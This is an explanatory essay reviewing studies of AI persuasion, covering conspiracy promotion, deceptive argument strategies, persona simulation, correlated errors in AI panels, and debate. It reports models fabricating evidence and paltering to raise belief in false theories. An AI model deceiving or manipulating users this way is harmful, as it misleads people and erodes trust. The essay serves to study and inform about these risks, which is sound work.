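If true arguments were reliably more persuasive, models should be better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after a model argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

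The table shows the average change in belief. The last column gives the share of false claims among those the models made in support of the theories. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the third.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
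| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing for the theory and against it, and removing its safeguards made little difference. In the first experiment, participants who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger, and the AI as more informative and collaborative, than participants who heard the case against it. Their trust in AI also rose more. The true side did have one advantage, since 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

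Instructing GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it didn't. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in those conversations belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as the standard model. The researchers had not preregistered this third experiment separately, but the instruction's effect was large.

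The remaining effect came mostly from true claims. A model can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, which researchers call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theories rose by 5 to 12 points across the first three experiments. Telling a model to be accurate therefore doesn't prevent one-sided evidence, and it doesn't always prevent false claims either. According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), models in Lin's election study spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the researchers had told them to stay truthful.

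GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, needed no accuracy instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can build a constraint against promoting falsehoods into a capable model. The other three models' results show that capability alone doesn't produce this constraint.

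Correction also worked well. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new copy of a model rebutted the AI's specific claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, participants who had heard the case against a theory also had a correction session, but the effect of that case persisted.

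The correction shows that beliefs of this kind can be reversed, but the conditions were unusually favourable. It came immediately, from a model that had the whole transcript, and participants had just confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Someone who closes the chat and repeats the argument a week later is unlikely to get a similar correction.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are wary of sharing content that may be false because doing so can damage their reputation. That caution may not extend to a landlord's argument against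 rent control, because opposing rent control is a respectable opinion.

### Doubting the figure but keeping the story

A reader who notices a dubious claim may still accept the argument it supports. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,360 deceptive arguments from models into eight strategies, then had Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments that each used one strategy. The 602 participants rated their views on ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars, on a seven-point scale before and after reading an argument. Half the arguments opposed the participant's initial view. A control group read arguments that used only facts.

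When the argument opposed the reader's view, two strategies changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. "Information manipulation", which means inventing data or presenting it selectively, moved people in the intended direction 70% of the time. "Uncertainty exploitation" succeeded 57% of the time. It involves keeping the central claim vague and leaving opponents to disprove it, for instance by dismissing the side effects of a ban on petrol cars as speculation and asking whether there is time to wait. Arguments that combined three common strategies did no better than the strongest single one.

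This seems to conflict with the 2025 result that telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. The results may differ because the Llama model was already filling long conversations with claims, and the instruction to fabricate made only slightly more of them inaccurate. Yeo and colleagues compared short texts of similar length, where a single invented statistic could be more striking than anything in the factual version. They also used only one text for each combination of strategy, topic and side, so some of the differences they found may reflect how well Claude happened to write a particular argument.

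Interviews with ten further participants, who thought aloud as they read, suggest how people can be persuaded by evidence they distrust. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but said that the situation seemed possible without the numbers. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, doubted a claim that electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by more than 90%, but still moved to the middle of the scale. Both rejected the number but accepted the causal explanation it supported. Ten people can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with the main study, where 53% of participants who gave reasons for changing their minds said that the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning.

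Knowledge of the topic gave some protection, particularly against the two most effective strategies. A high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, also gave some protection, but more against other strategies. Knowledge is the less reassuring protection because people often turn to a model when they know little about a subject. The researchers chose topics on which many people had no firm view, so the effects may be smaller on issues that people already care about.

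### Is it rational to be persuaded this way?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) argues that models change minds the same way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Most of the supposed tricks of persuasion turn out to matter less than relevant information. Stafford thinks this is good news, since a public that responds to evidence is in better shape than one that responds to tricks. He also expects persuasion to be self-limiting, because rival advocates will answer back, reality constrains what anyone can argue for long, and people will stop trusting models that prove unreliable. People have also lived for centuries with books, which can be full of lies too.

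Costello and colleagues later published experiments that support part of Stafford's argument. The participants who came to believe more in a conspiracy theory gave up that belief when they heard a specific rebuttal, as people who respond to reasons should. Debunking also remained effective when the model had to tell the truth.

But being rational about evidence also involves telling good evidence from bad, and the participants did this poorly. Their belief in mostly false theories rose about as much after one conversation as it fell after another. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments hardly noticed when more of a persuader's claims were wrong. A person who gives a false statistic the same weight as a true one is responding to what looks like evidence, which is a much weaker kind of rationality than Stafford's argument requires. He comes close to this point when he compares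 the models' inaccuracy to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

His prediction that unreliable models will lose trust also depends on people finding out which models are unreliable. Participants in Jones and colleagues' quiz learned which model to trust only when they saw the correct answers, and trust in AI rose after the conversations that misled people about conspiracy theories. The comparison with books is also weaker here, because a critic who finds an error in a book can warn its other readers, whereas a chatbot writes a new argument for each user that usually nobody else sees.

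Stafford's optimism is reasonable when the model's answer is accurate and meant to be balanced. A reader who follows the facts will then usually end up closer to the truth, and the density of claims that makes AI so persuasive becomes an advantage. When the model is instructed to argue one side, accurate claims can still mislead. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when 94% of its supporting claims were accurate enough that fact-checkers didn't class them as false.

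## Viewpoints voiced as a person or an expert

The rent-control user could have asked for the same arguments without mentioning a landlord. Casting the model as a landlord adds no facts, but it implies that the speaker knows the rental business from experience and that other landlords would say much the same. A persona can imply expertise, as "tax adviser" does, or that the speaker represents a group, as "retired factory worker in Ohio" does. These two implications need separate tests, because a model may know a great deal about tax law but has no experience of factory work.

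### What an expert's name adds

Researchers can measure the effect of claimed expertise by keeping the persuader the same and changing who people think it is. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment with Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. All talked to ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds, but the researchers told some that their partner was ChatGPT, some that it was a human expert and some that it was a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty in the false beliefs fell in every group, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view. Believing that the partner was a human expert increased the change, but believing that it was ChatGPT did not.

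The underlying paper, *Artificial Influence?*, compared both labels with the fellow respondent baseline in a study of 1,690 participants. The expert label did significantly better than the baseline, but the ChatGPT label didn't. This doesn't by itself show that the expert label did better than the ChatGPT label, because one comparison can reach statistical significance and the other miss it even when the two labels differ little.

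*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) compared how persuasive a model was when it was labelled an AI and when it was labelled an "expert". The 955 participants had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief that they held. Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Making the model sound more human had no significant effect either. A weakness of the comparison is that the "expert" label didn't specify a human. Only 45% of the people in that group clearly described a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, although excluding the suspicious ones did not change the result.

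*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compared an "AI" label with a "human" one and concluded that chatbots persuade people despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. None of these experiments suggests that people defer to a chatbot because it is a chatbot. It is still unclear whether a human expert's name makes a long, factual conversation much more persuasive, but most of the persuasion happens without one.

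A short piece of advice gives readers less to judge it by, so the apparent source may matter more. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested the effects of source labels and writing style separately. They wrote three versions of each piece of advice with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning: one in the neutral style of an AI assistant, one in the structured, principle-based style of a certified financial planner and one in the informal style of an online forum. They showed the texts to 285 US adults with a correct source label, a wrong one or none.

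Without labels, readers rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten scales, by up to 0.6 standard deviations. Some of that gap is fair, because they found the planner's version easier to read. But they also thought it suited the person's situation better, was less likely to mislead and carried less risk of financial harm, even though both versions recommended the same thing for the same reasons. Labels mattered most for the AI-style text. Calling it an expert's work raised its ratings for fit and overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label.

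The expert label may also have made readers less attentive. Under an AI label, they rated the planner's style as more readable and less misleading than the AI's. Under an expert label, they mostly noticed differences in readability. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that readers scrutinize text when it is labeled as AI and defer to it when it is labeled as expert, but their analysis of the ratings was descriptive, and participants had no money at stake. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports that expert labels most clearly affected how knowledgeable the source seemed. It describes an experiment with 285 US adults and a very similar design, so it may not be independent evidence.

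Someone who types "answer as a certified financial planner" knows that no planner is involved, so the label results don't apply directly. The style results still apply, because the persona can make advice look safer and better suited to the user without improving its substance. If the user then pastes the answer into a family group chat as "what a financial planner would say", the relatives are in nearly the same position as readers who saw the wrong label.

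### How a prompt becomes a typical member of a group

A model can speak for a group only if its answers resemble those of the group's members, and there is a basic reason to doubt that they do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that online text rarely records who wrote it. People with impaired vision, for example, seldom mention it when giving an opinion on immigration. The phrase "person with impaired vision" therefore appears mostly in text about such people, which outsiders may well have written, and a model prompted with the phrase draws on that text. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a typical answer over the range of answers that a group would give.

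Wang and colleagues tested both predictions with 3,200 human participants, 16 American identities and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Members of each group answered open-ended questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers instructed the models to answer from the perspective of each identity. They then used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

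When models were asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America, their answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The figure was 16 for non-binary people. It was 23 for White people, perhaps because White Americans seldom mention their own race and others do. The same problem appeared on political questions for some groups, though much less for White people. When GPT-4 gave its view of immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, identity made little difference to anyone's answers and the problem disappeared.

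The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, models often described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants brought up complications that the models missed. One used both he/him and they/them, and another mentioned misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary. Raising the model's randomness setting produced gibberish before it made the answers as varied as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of real group members, but helped less with White personas.

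These models are old, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found related failures in newer ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for their answers. For comparison, the researchers built a lookup table of each demographic group's most common answers. On American social attitudes, the best model was only as accurate as the table, which was right 59% of the time. On values across 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

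The models also treated identity as far more decisive than it is. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The calculation behind these figures is:

share explained by group = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose variation between groups is 1 and variation within them is 9, so group membership explains 10% of the total. A model that gets every group's average right but shrinks the variation within groups to 0.5 will raise that share to 67%. The lack of variety that Wang and colleagues found could therefore produce a caricature even if the models got the average conservative and the average liberal right. In practice the models also got the averages wrong, exaggerating the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. A team that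 used the simulated answers to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in at least half of cases.

The larger, more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one, and often more. Asking a model for the probability of each possible answer, instead of one answer in character, made the overall spread of opinion considerably more realistic. On American attitudes, it came close to the real spread. For someone curious about landlords, "how would landlords' views on this divide?" is probably a better question than "you are a landlord, what do you think?"

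Chen and colleagues tested only demographic prompts, but adding biographical detail may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that richer personas don't reliably behave more like people and often become less diverse. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) offers a plausible reason. A survey records that somebody opposes a policy but not how much they care about it, and a persona prompt turns every such answer into an instruction about how to behave. In its simulations, removing polarising statements from the personas reduced polarisation, but adding non-political statements did not weaken the influence of partisan identity. Personas built from interviews might do better, since people in interviews bring up what matters to them.

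Models given a persona do not always reproduce stereotypes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked recent models about a variety of Dutch associated with young people of many ethnic backgrounds. When the prompt made the model a member of the group, its associations tended to run against the stereotype. This is a reason not to assume that a persona's errors will follow the stereotype, though an answer that avoids the stereotype can still differ from what members of the group think.

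The choice of model can also affect which group appears keenest on something. *MatrAIx* (2026) had GPT, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku models play the same personas, then ranked groups of personas by outcome. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because many comparisons found no detectable difference between groups.

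### Why a consistent persona seems authentic

People tend to believe a speaker whose answers stay consistent. This makes some sense with a human, because it is hard to invent a life and answer an hour of questions about it without slipping. A model is given the persona's description for every reply, so consistency mainly shows that it is following the description. If the description is wrong, or the model has learned an inaccurate picture of the persona's group, the answers will be consistently wrong.

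In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. In open conversations of nine turns, the personas' answers to a questionnaire about themselves stayed stable, but AI raters found that the behaviour of those with high or moderate symptoms drifted from the description. Asking a persona whether it still feels the same way is therefore a poor check even on consistency. Fixed questions about school situations removed up to 97% of the drift. The researchers stress that stable personas aren't necessarily accurate portrayals of people with ADHD.

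A high score for following the persona can be a sign that the model is exaggerating its traits. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) points out that the easiest way to keep personas with a strong trait ranked above those with a weak one is to push both to the extremes. Researchers often don't check whether the simulated population matches the real one. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a review in which only 35% of 63 persona studies reported anything about representativeness.

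In *AI representing personas representing user groups*, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to personas based on real data. They used software that sorts survey respondents into groups and gives each group a name and a face. When a user asks a question, the software looks up how the group answered related survey items, and a GPT model turns those results into a reply in character. The survey covered 10,260 Americans' views on AI and related technologies. The 56 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, had to decide whether "Mark" or "Linda" would be a good customer for a company's AI products. They explored one persona by chat and the other through a written profile.

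The chat was easier and more enjoyable than the profile, but participants were not significantly more confident in their answers. The researchers found seven problems with it:

| Problem | What participants experienced | Participants, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden persona | They felt they were talking to a go-between and not to Linda | 33 |
| Confusing group statistics | Percentages made it hard to picture one person | 28 |
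| Lack of agency | The persona had no strong opinions and never changed its mind | 25 |
| Hidden information | They had to ask for facts that the profile simply displayed | 23 |
| Selective attention | Replies were off-topic, inconsistent or misread the data | 19 |
| Hidden interface | The chat had no colours, sections or buttons to guide them | 13 |
| Cold start | They did not know what to ask first | 8 |

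The two most common problems arose partly because the persona accurately reported the group's views. Asked about driverless cars, it replied that "as a group, we are skeptical" and that 59% thought their widespread use would be bad for society. One participant complained that such answers didn't feel personal, and another wanted Linda to have opinions of her own. A developer who met these requests would remove the percentages, and users would no longer see that 41% of the group had not said this. Other participants, however, used the numbers to avoid stereotyping.

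Participants tended to trust the personas even though the researchers had not explained in detail how the software made them. When one persona contradicted itself, which the researchers had not programmed it to do, a participant decided that this was "actually what makes it human". If users take both consistent and contradictory answers as signs of a real person, almost nothing in the conversation can count against the persona, and they need outside information to compare it with.

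### Trusting the familiar suggestion

Many users judge an AI's viewpoint by what they already think. In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (2026), Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 18 employees of a global technology company while they used an AI tool on a current or recent problem from work. The tool had four GPT-4 agents playing a designer, an engineer, a machine-learning researcher and a "Sage" who summarised the discussion. The employees tended to trust suggestions that matched solutions they were already considering. When a suggestion was unfamiliar, they wanted sources or an explanation.

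The workers accepted advice selectively. They were less ready to accept an unfamiliar idea from the engineer agent than a familiar one, even though an engineer had apparently proposed both. The agent's role shaped what they expected to hear, but it wasn't enough to make them trust the advice. Most had never thought of a language model as having a perspective. One data scientist explained that she could interpret a colleague's opinion because she knew what the colleague had worked on and probably wanted, but she couldn't do this with a model. Asking for sources is a sensible substitute for that knowledge.

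Familiar suggestions also need checking. An agent's agreement, like an argument written on request, is weak evidence if it was likely whatever the plan's merits. In this study, the workers had described the problem themselves, and the researchers had told the agents to build on one another's replies in a "yes, and" spirit. Both made agreement more likely. Favoring familiar suggestions keeps out some bad new ideas, but it also lets through mistakes that a worker and a model share and makes the worker more confident in them.

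The workers were partly aware of this. They valued colleagues who challenged them and wanted the tool to do the same, yet they found its unfamiliar ideas the hardest to trust. Some of this may be specific to the group, since they worked for a company that makes AI products and used a model that was already getting old in 2024. The interviews also covered only what the workers said about the suggestions, not what they later did with them.

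### Preparing to talk to real people

The same workers suggested a use for simulated perspectives that doesn't depend on accuracy. They often hesitated to approach colleagues because they didn't know whom to ask, couldn't find a time or feared asking a stupid question. They imagined using the tool as a "staging area" before a real conversation. A software developer wanted to try out her security plan on it before facing the company's security reviewers. She could fix any real hole the simulated reviewer pointed out, whether or not an actual reviewer would have noticed it, and a silly objection would take only a few minutes of her time.

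This fits Wang and colleagues' distinction between supplementing human participants, for instance in a pilot study, and replacing them. They also found that giving a model random personas with hobbies and pets produced at least as wide a range of ideas as giving it demographic identities, without attributing views to a real group.

Users should be careful about letting the model decide whose viewpoints to include. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to invent people for simulated chats. Professionals are about 10% of the world's workers but made up 27% to 62% of the invented people, depending on the model. Farm workers and labourers in elementary jobs are 40% of the real workforce but never exceeded 7% of the invented people. A worker in Adavi and colleagues' study similarly worried that the tool's three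 specialists might leave out someone the decision affected indirectly.

Talking to the real people supplies facts that the model never had. A product manager in the study wanted to filter certain emails out of users' inboxes, and said that her engineer could tell her whether the necessary data existed. Talking to real people also tests the simulation. The rent-control user could write down the simulation's prediction of what would happen under a cap, then ask a few local landlords what they plan to do. If one says that she would keep her flats because her tenants rarely move, the user has learned something that a simulation of a typical landlord might never have included.

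A few landlords can't tell the user how common that view is, which would take a survey or rental records. But they can answer follow-up questions from experience, and the policy will affect them. A compliance manager in the study consulted colleagues partly because they would have to follow the contracts she settled. They were more likely to follow a contract if she had asked them about its risks before settling the terms.

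## Panels and debates of simulated viewpoints

A user who can't reach any real landlords can ask the model for several simulated ones, or for a landlord, a tenant and an economist who argue with one another. Some products do this by default. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes Moot, an app that puts a user's life decision to five AI personas named The General, The Sage, The Skeptic, The Diplomat and The Architect, who debate it and then vote. If all five recommend leaving a job, the user may feel that five advisers have considered the matter. The more often the five make the same mistakes, the less their vote should count.

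### Counting independent voices

Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five advisers judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. When all five agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. With more advisers of this kind, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%, a result called the Condorcet jury theorem. But if one adviser forms a judgment and the other four repeat it, their agreement adds no evidence, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

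Most panels fall between these extremes. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent voices:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In a panel of n voices, let r be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the voices always err together. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n, but correlated errors make that variance 1 + (n − 1)r times larger. The panel is therefore only as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voices. Five voices with r = 0.8 count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Twenty would count as only 1.23, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 in this case.

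The majority's accuracy depends on the pattern of shared errors as well as the effective number. Suppose five personas are each right 70% of the time. They all repeat one judgment in 80% of cases and judge separately in the other 20%, which makes r 0.8. Their majority is then right 73% of the time, and a unanimous vote is right 71% of the time. A user who was 70% confident after one reply should therefore barely change their confidence after a unanimous vote. A split vote is better evidence in this example, with the majority right 81% of the time, because the personas can only split when they have judged separately.

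### Why the personas err together

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel much like Moot's. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judged over two rounds whether a given text supported a claim. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86, so the three voices were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. Arguments in the second round mostly resembled those in the first. Ji also rewrote the personas' instructions, but 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version. The roles changed how readily the panel accepted a claim, and the first speaker tended to pull the others towards its role's usual verdict, but none of the three could supply evidence that the others lacked.

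Asking one model the same question many times has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Each model's repeated answers varied around its average for the question, and these variations were almost perfectly independent of each other. Averaging many answers therefore removes the variation but leaves the error in the model's average. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that for yes-or-no questions, a vote among repeated answers converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

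Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, at 90.9% correct, but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

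The most capable models may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. But among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers, so a second opinion from a rival company's chatbot may be less independent than it seems. Adding weaker models made their panel more independent but slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone, because the weaker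 models were often wrong.

Discussion before a vote can reduce independence further. In one set-up in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a Llama model conformed to a wrong majority of six other agents about 70% of the time, and to a wrong majority of three about 33% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and let panels of seven deliberate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of mixed models, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Moot's personas debate before they vote, so they may have disagreed at first even when their recommendation is unanimous.

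### How people respond to a panel

People give a lot of weight to agreement among AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. After a first guess, each person saw advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o turned their reasoning into prose.

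With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. With five advisers, accuracy was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

The advisers' agreement made a much larger difference. The table covers cases where most of a three-AI panel contradicted the person's first answer.

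| Task | Person switched when the panel was right: unanimous | Same, split 2–1 | Person held firm when the panel was wrong: unanimous | Same, split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people who started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five when all three AIs were wrong. When one AI disagreed with the others, the share who kept the right answer roughly tripled, but the share who accepted a good correction halved. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible here, because the advisers were more accurate when they agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign agreement at random, so some unanimous errors may have involved unusually misleading profiles.

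In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the panel split three to two, people mostly ignored the majority, their accuracy didn't improve, and their confidence fell on two of the three tasks. With another 88 participants, the researchers gave three-AI panels human faces, names and a chatty tone, but none of these changed accuracy or reliance on average. This suggests that the unanimous vote of Moot's characters may affect users more than their names and personalities do.

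Agreement among AI agents also affects people's opinions, at least on factual matters. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss a factual statement and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents. Participants reported their opinion and confidence before the discussion and throughout its four rounds. In the majority group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority group, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The third group began like the minority group, but the agents gradually converged as the two supporters switched to opposing the participant in rounds three and four.

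On factual statements, a unanimous majority changed opinions fastest and furthest, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than gradual convergence did. A lone dissenter changed them least. By the middle of the discussion, confidence had risen more in the majority group than in the minority group. Gradual convergence raised confidence later, but the increase lasted, and confidence also ended well above the minority group's level. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. On questions of values, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

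The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the agents' agreement from the effect of their arguments, because three opponents also present more opposing arguments than one does. Participants' comments suggest that they considered how the agents behaved as a group as well as what they argued. Some dismissed the agents who supported them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Others found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and became surer of their original view. So staged unanimity can backfire, but only with users who notice that it is staged.

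### Debates among personas

Since a dissenting voice makes people more careful, a panel designed to disagree might improve their judgment. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 40 people at a university. Each person explored eight issues, such as universal basic income and banning TikTok in schools. For four of the issues, GPT-4 simulated a round table of personas that participants could edit or replace. For the other four, participants used ArgumentSearch, a search page that lists arguments for and against side by side.

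An eye-tracker measured the share of reading time participants spent on views opposed to their own, adjusted for the number of personas on each side. The average share was 52% in the debates and 54% on the search page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated their position and confidence before and after each issue, and their positions moved slightly from where they started, by about the same amount with either system.

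Letting participants choose the personas seems to have weakened the debates. On average, they chose nearly one more persona who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who chose a larger share of opponents changed their views more (a correlation of 0.38), though this may be because open-minded people are more likely to do both. The debates may have helped the people most prone to favour their own side, but the effect was marginal on one eye-tracking measure and absent on the other.

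If anything, the comparison favored the debates, because Shi and colleagues excluded sessions in which people had picked only personas from one side and so looked at only that side. Their measures also can't show whether anyone's judgment improved. People can look at an argument without weighing it, and moving away from an initial opinion is an improvement only if that opinion was mistaken or too confident.

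Choosing personas can be useful when people have a reason to seek out disagreement. Liu, Shah and colleagues (*Perspectra*, 2026) asked 18 people to develop research proposals with simulated experts. Participants showed more critical thinking and revised their proposals more often in a forum where they could call particular experts into separate threads than in an ordinary group chat. Both versions used a panel, so the study supports giving users control over a panel but doesn't show that a panel is better than one assistant.

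### Two debaters instead of one advocate

Questions with a known answer allow a stricter test. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, gave an early reason to prefer debate. It reported that making debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy, while making lone consultants more persuasive lowered it. Consultants who argued for wrong answers gained the most from being more persuasive.

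In that experiment, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test using disputed claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade masks work. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued from relevant sources, either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant, and participants could question it over three rounds.

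Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single consultant. The consultant was persuasive whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. When it argued for the truth, 75% of participants with a wrong answer switched to the right one, but when it argued for a falsehood, only 49% of those with a right answer kept it. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates ended in a switch from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was under five points and could have been due to chance.

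Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single advocate. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Combining the votes of several people who had read the debate separately raised accuracy to between 62% and 65%, and letting people discuss it afterwards brought no further improvement.

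A one-sided case misleads by leaving out evidence, and debate works by restoring it. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and ten flips give seven heads and three tails. If one advocate lists every head and a rival lists every tail, the listener knows all ten results and can be 94% sure that the coin favours heads. Neither advocate has to be fair, as long as each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out.

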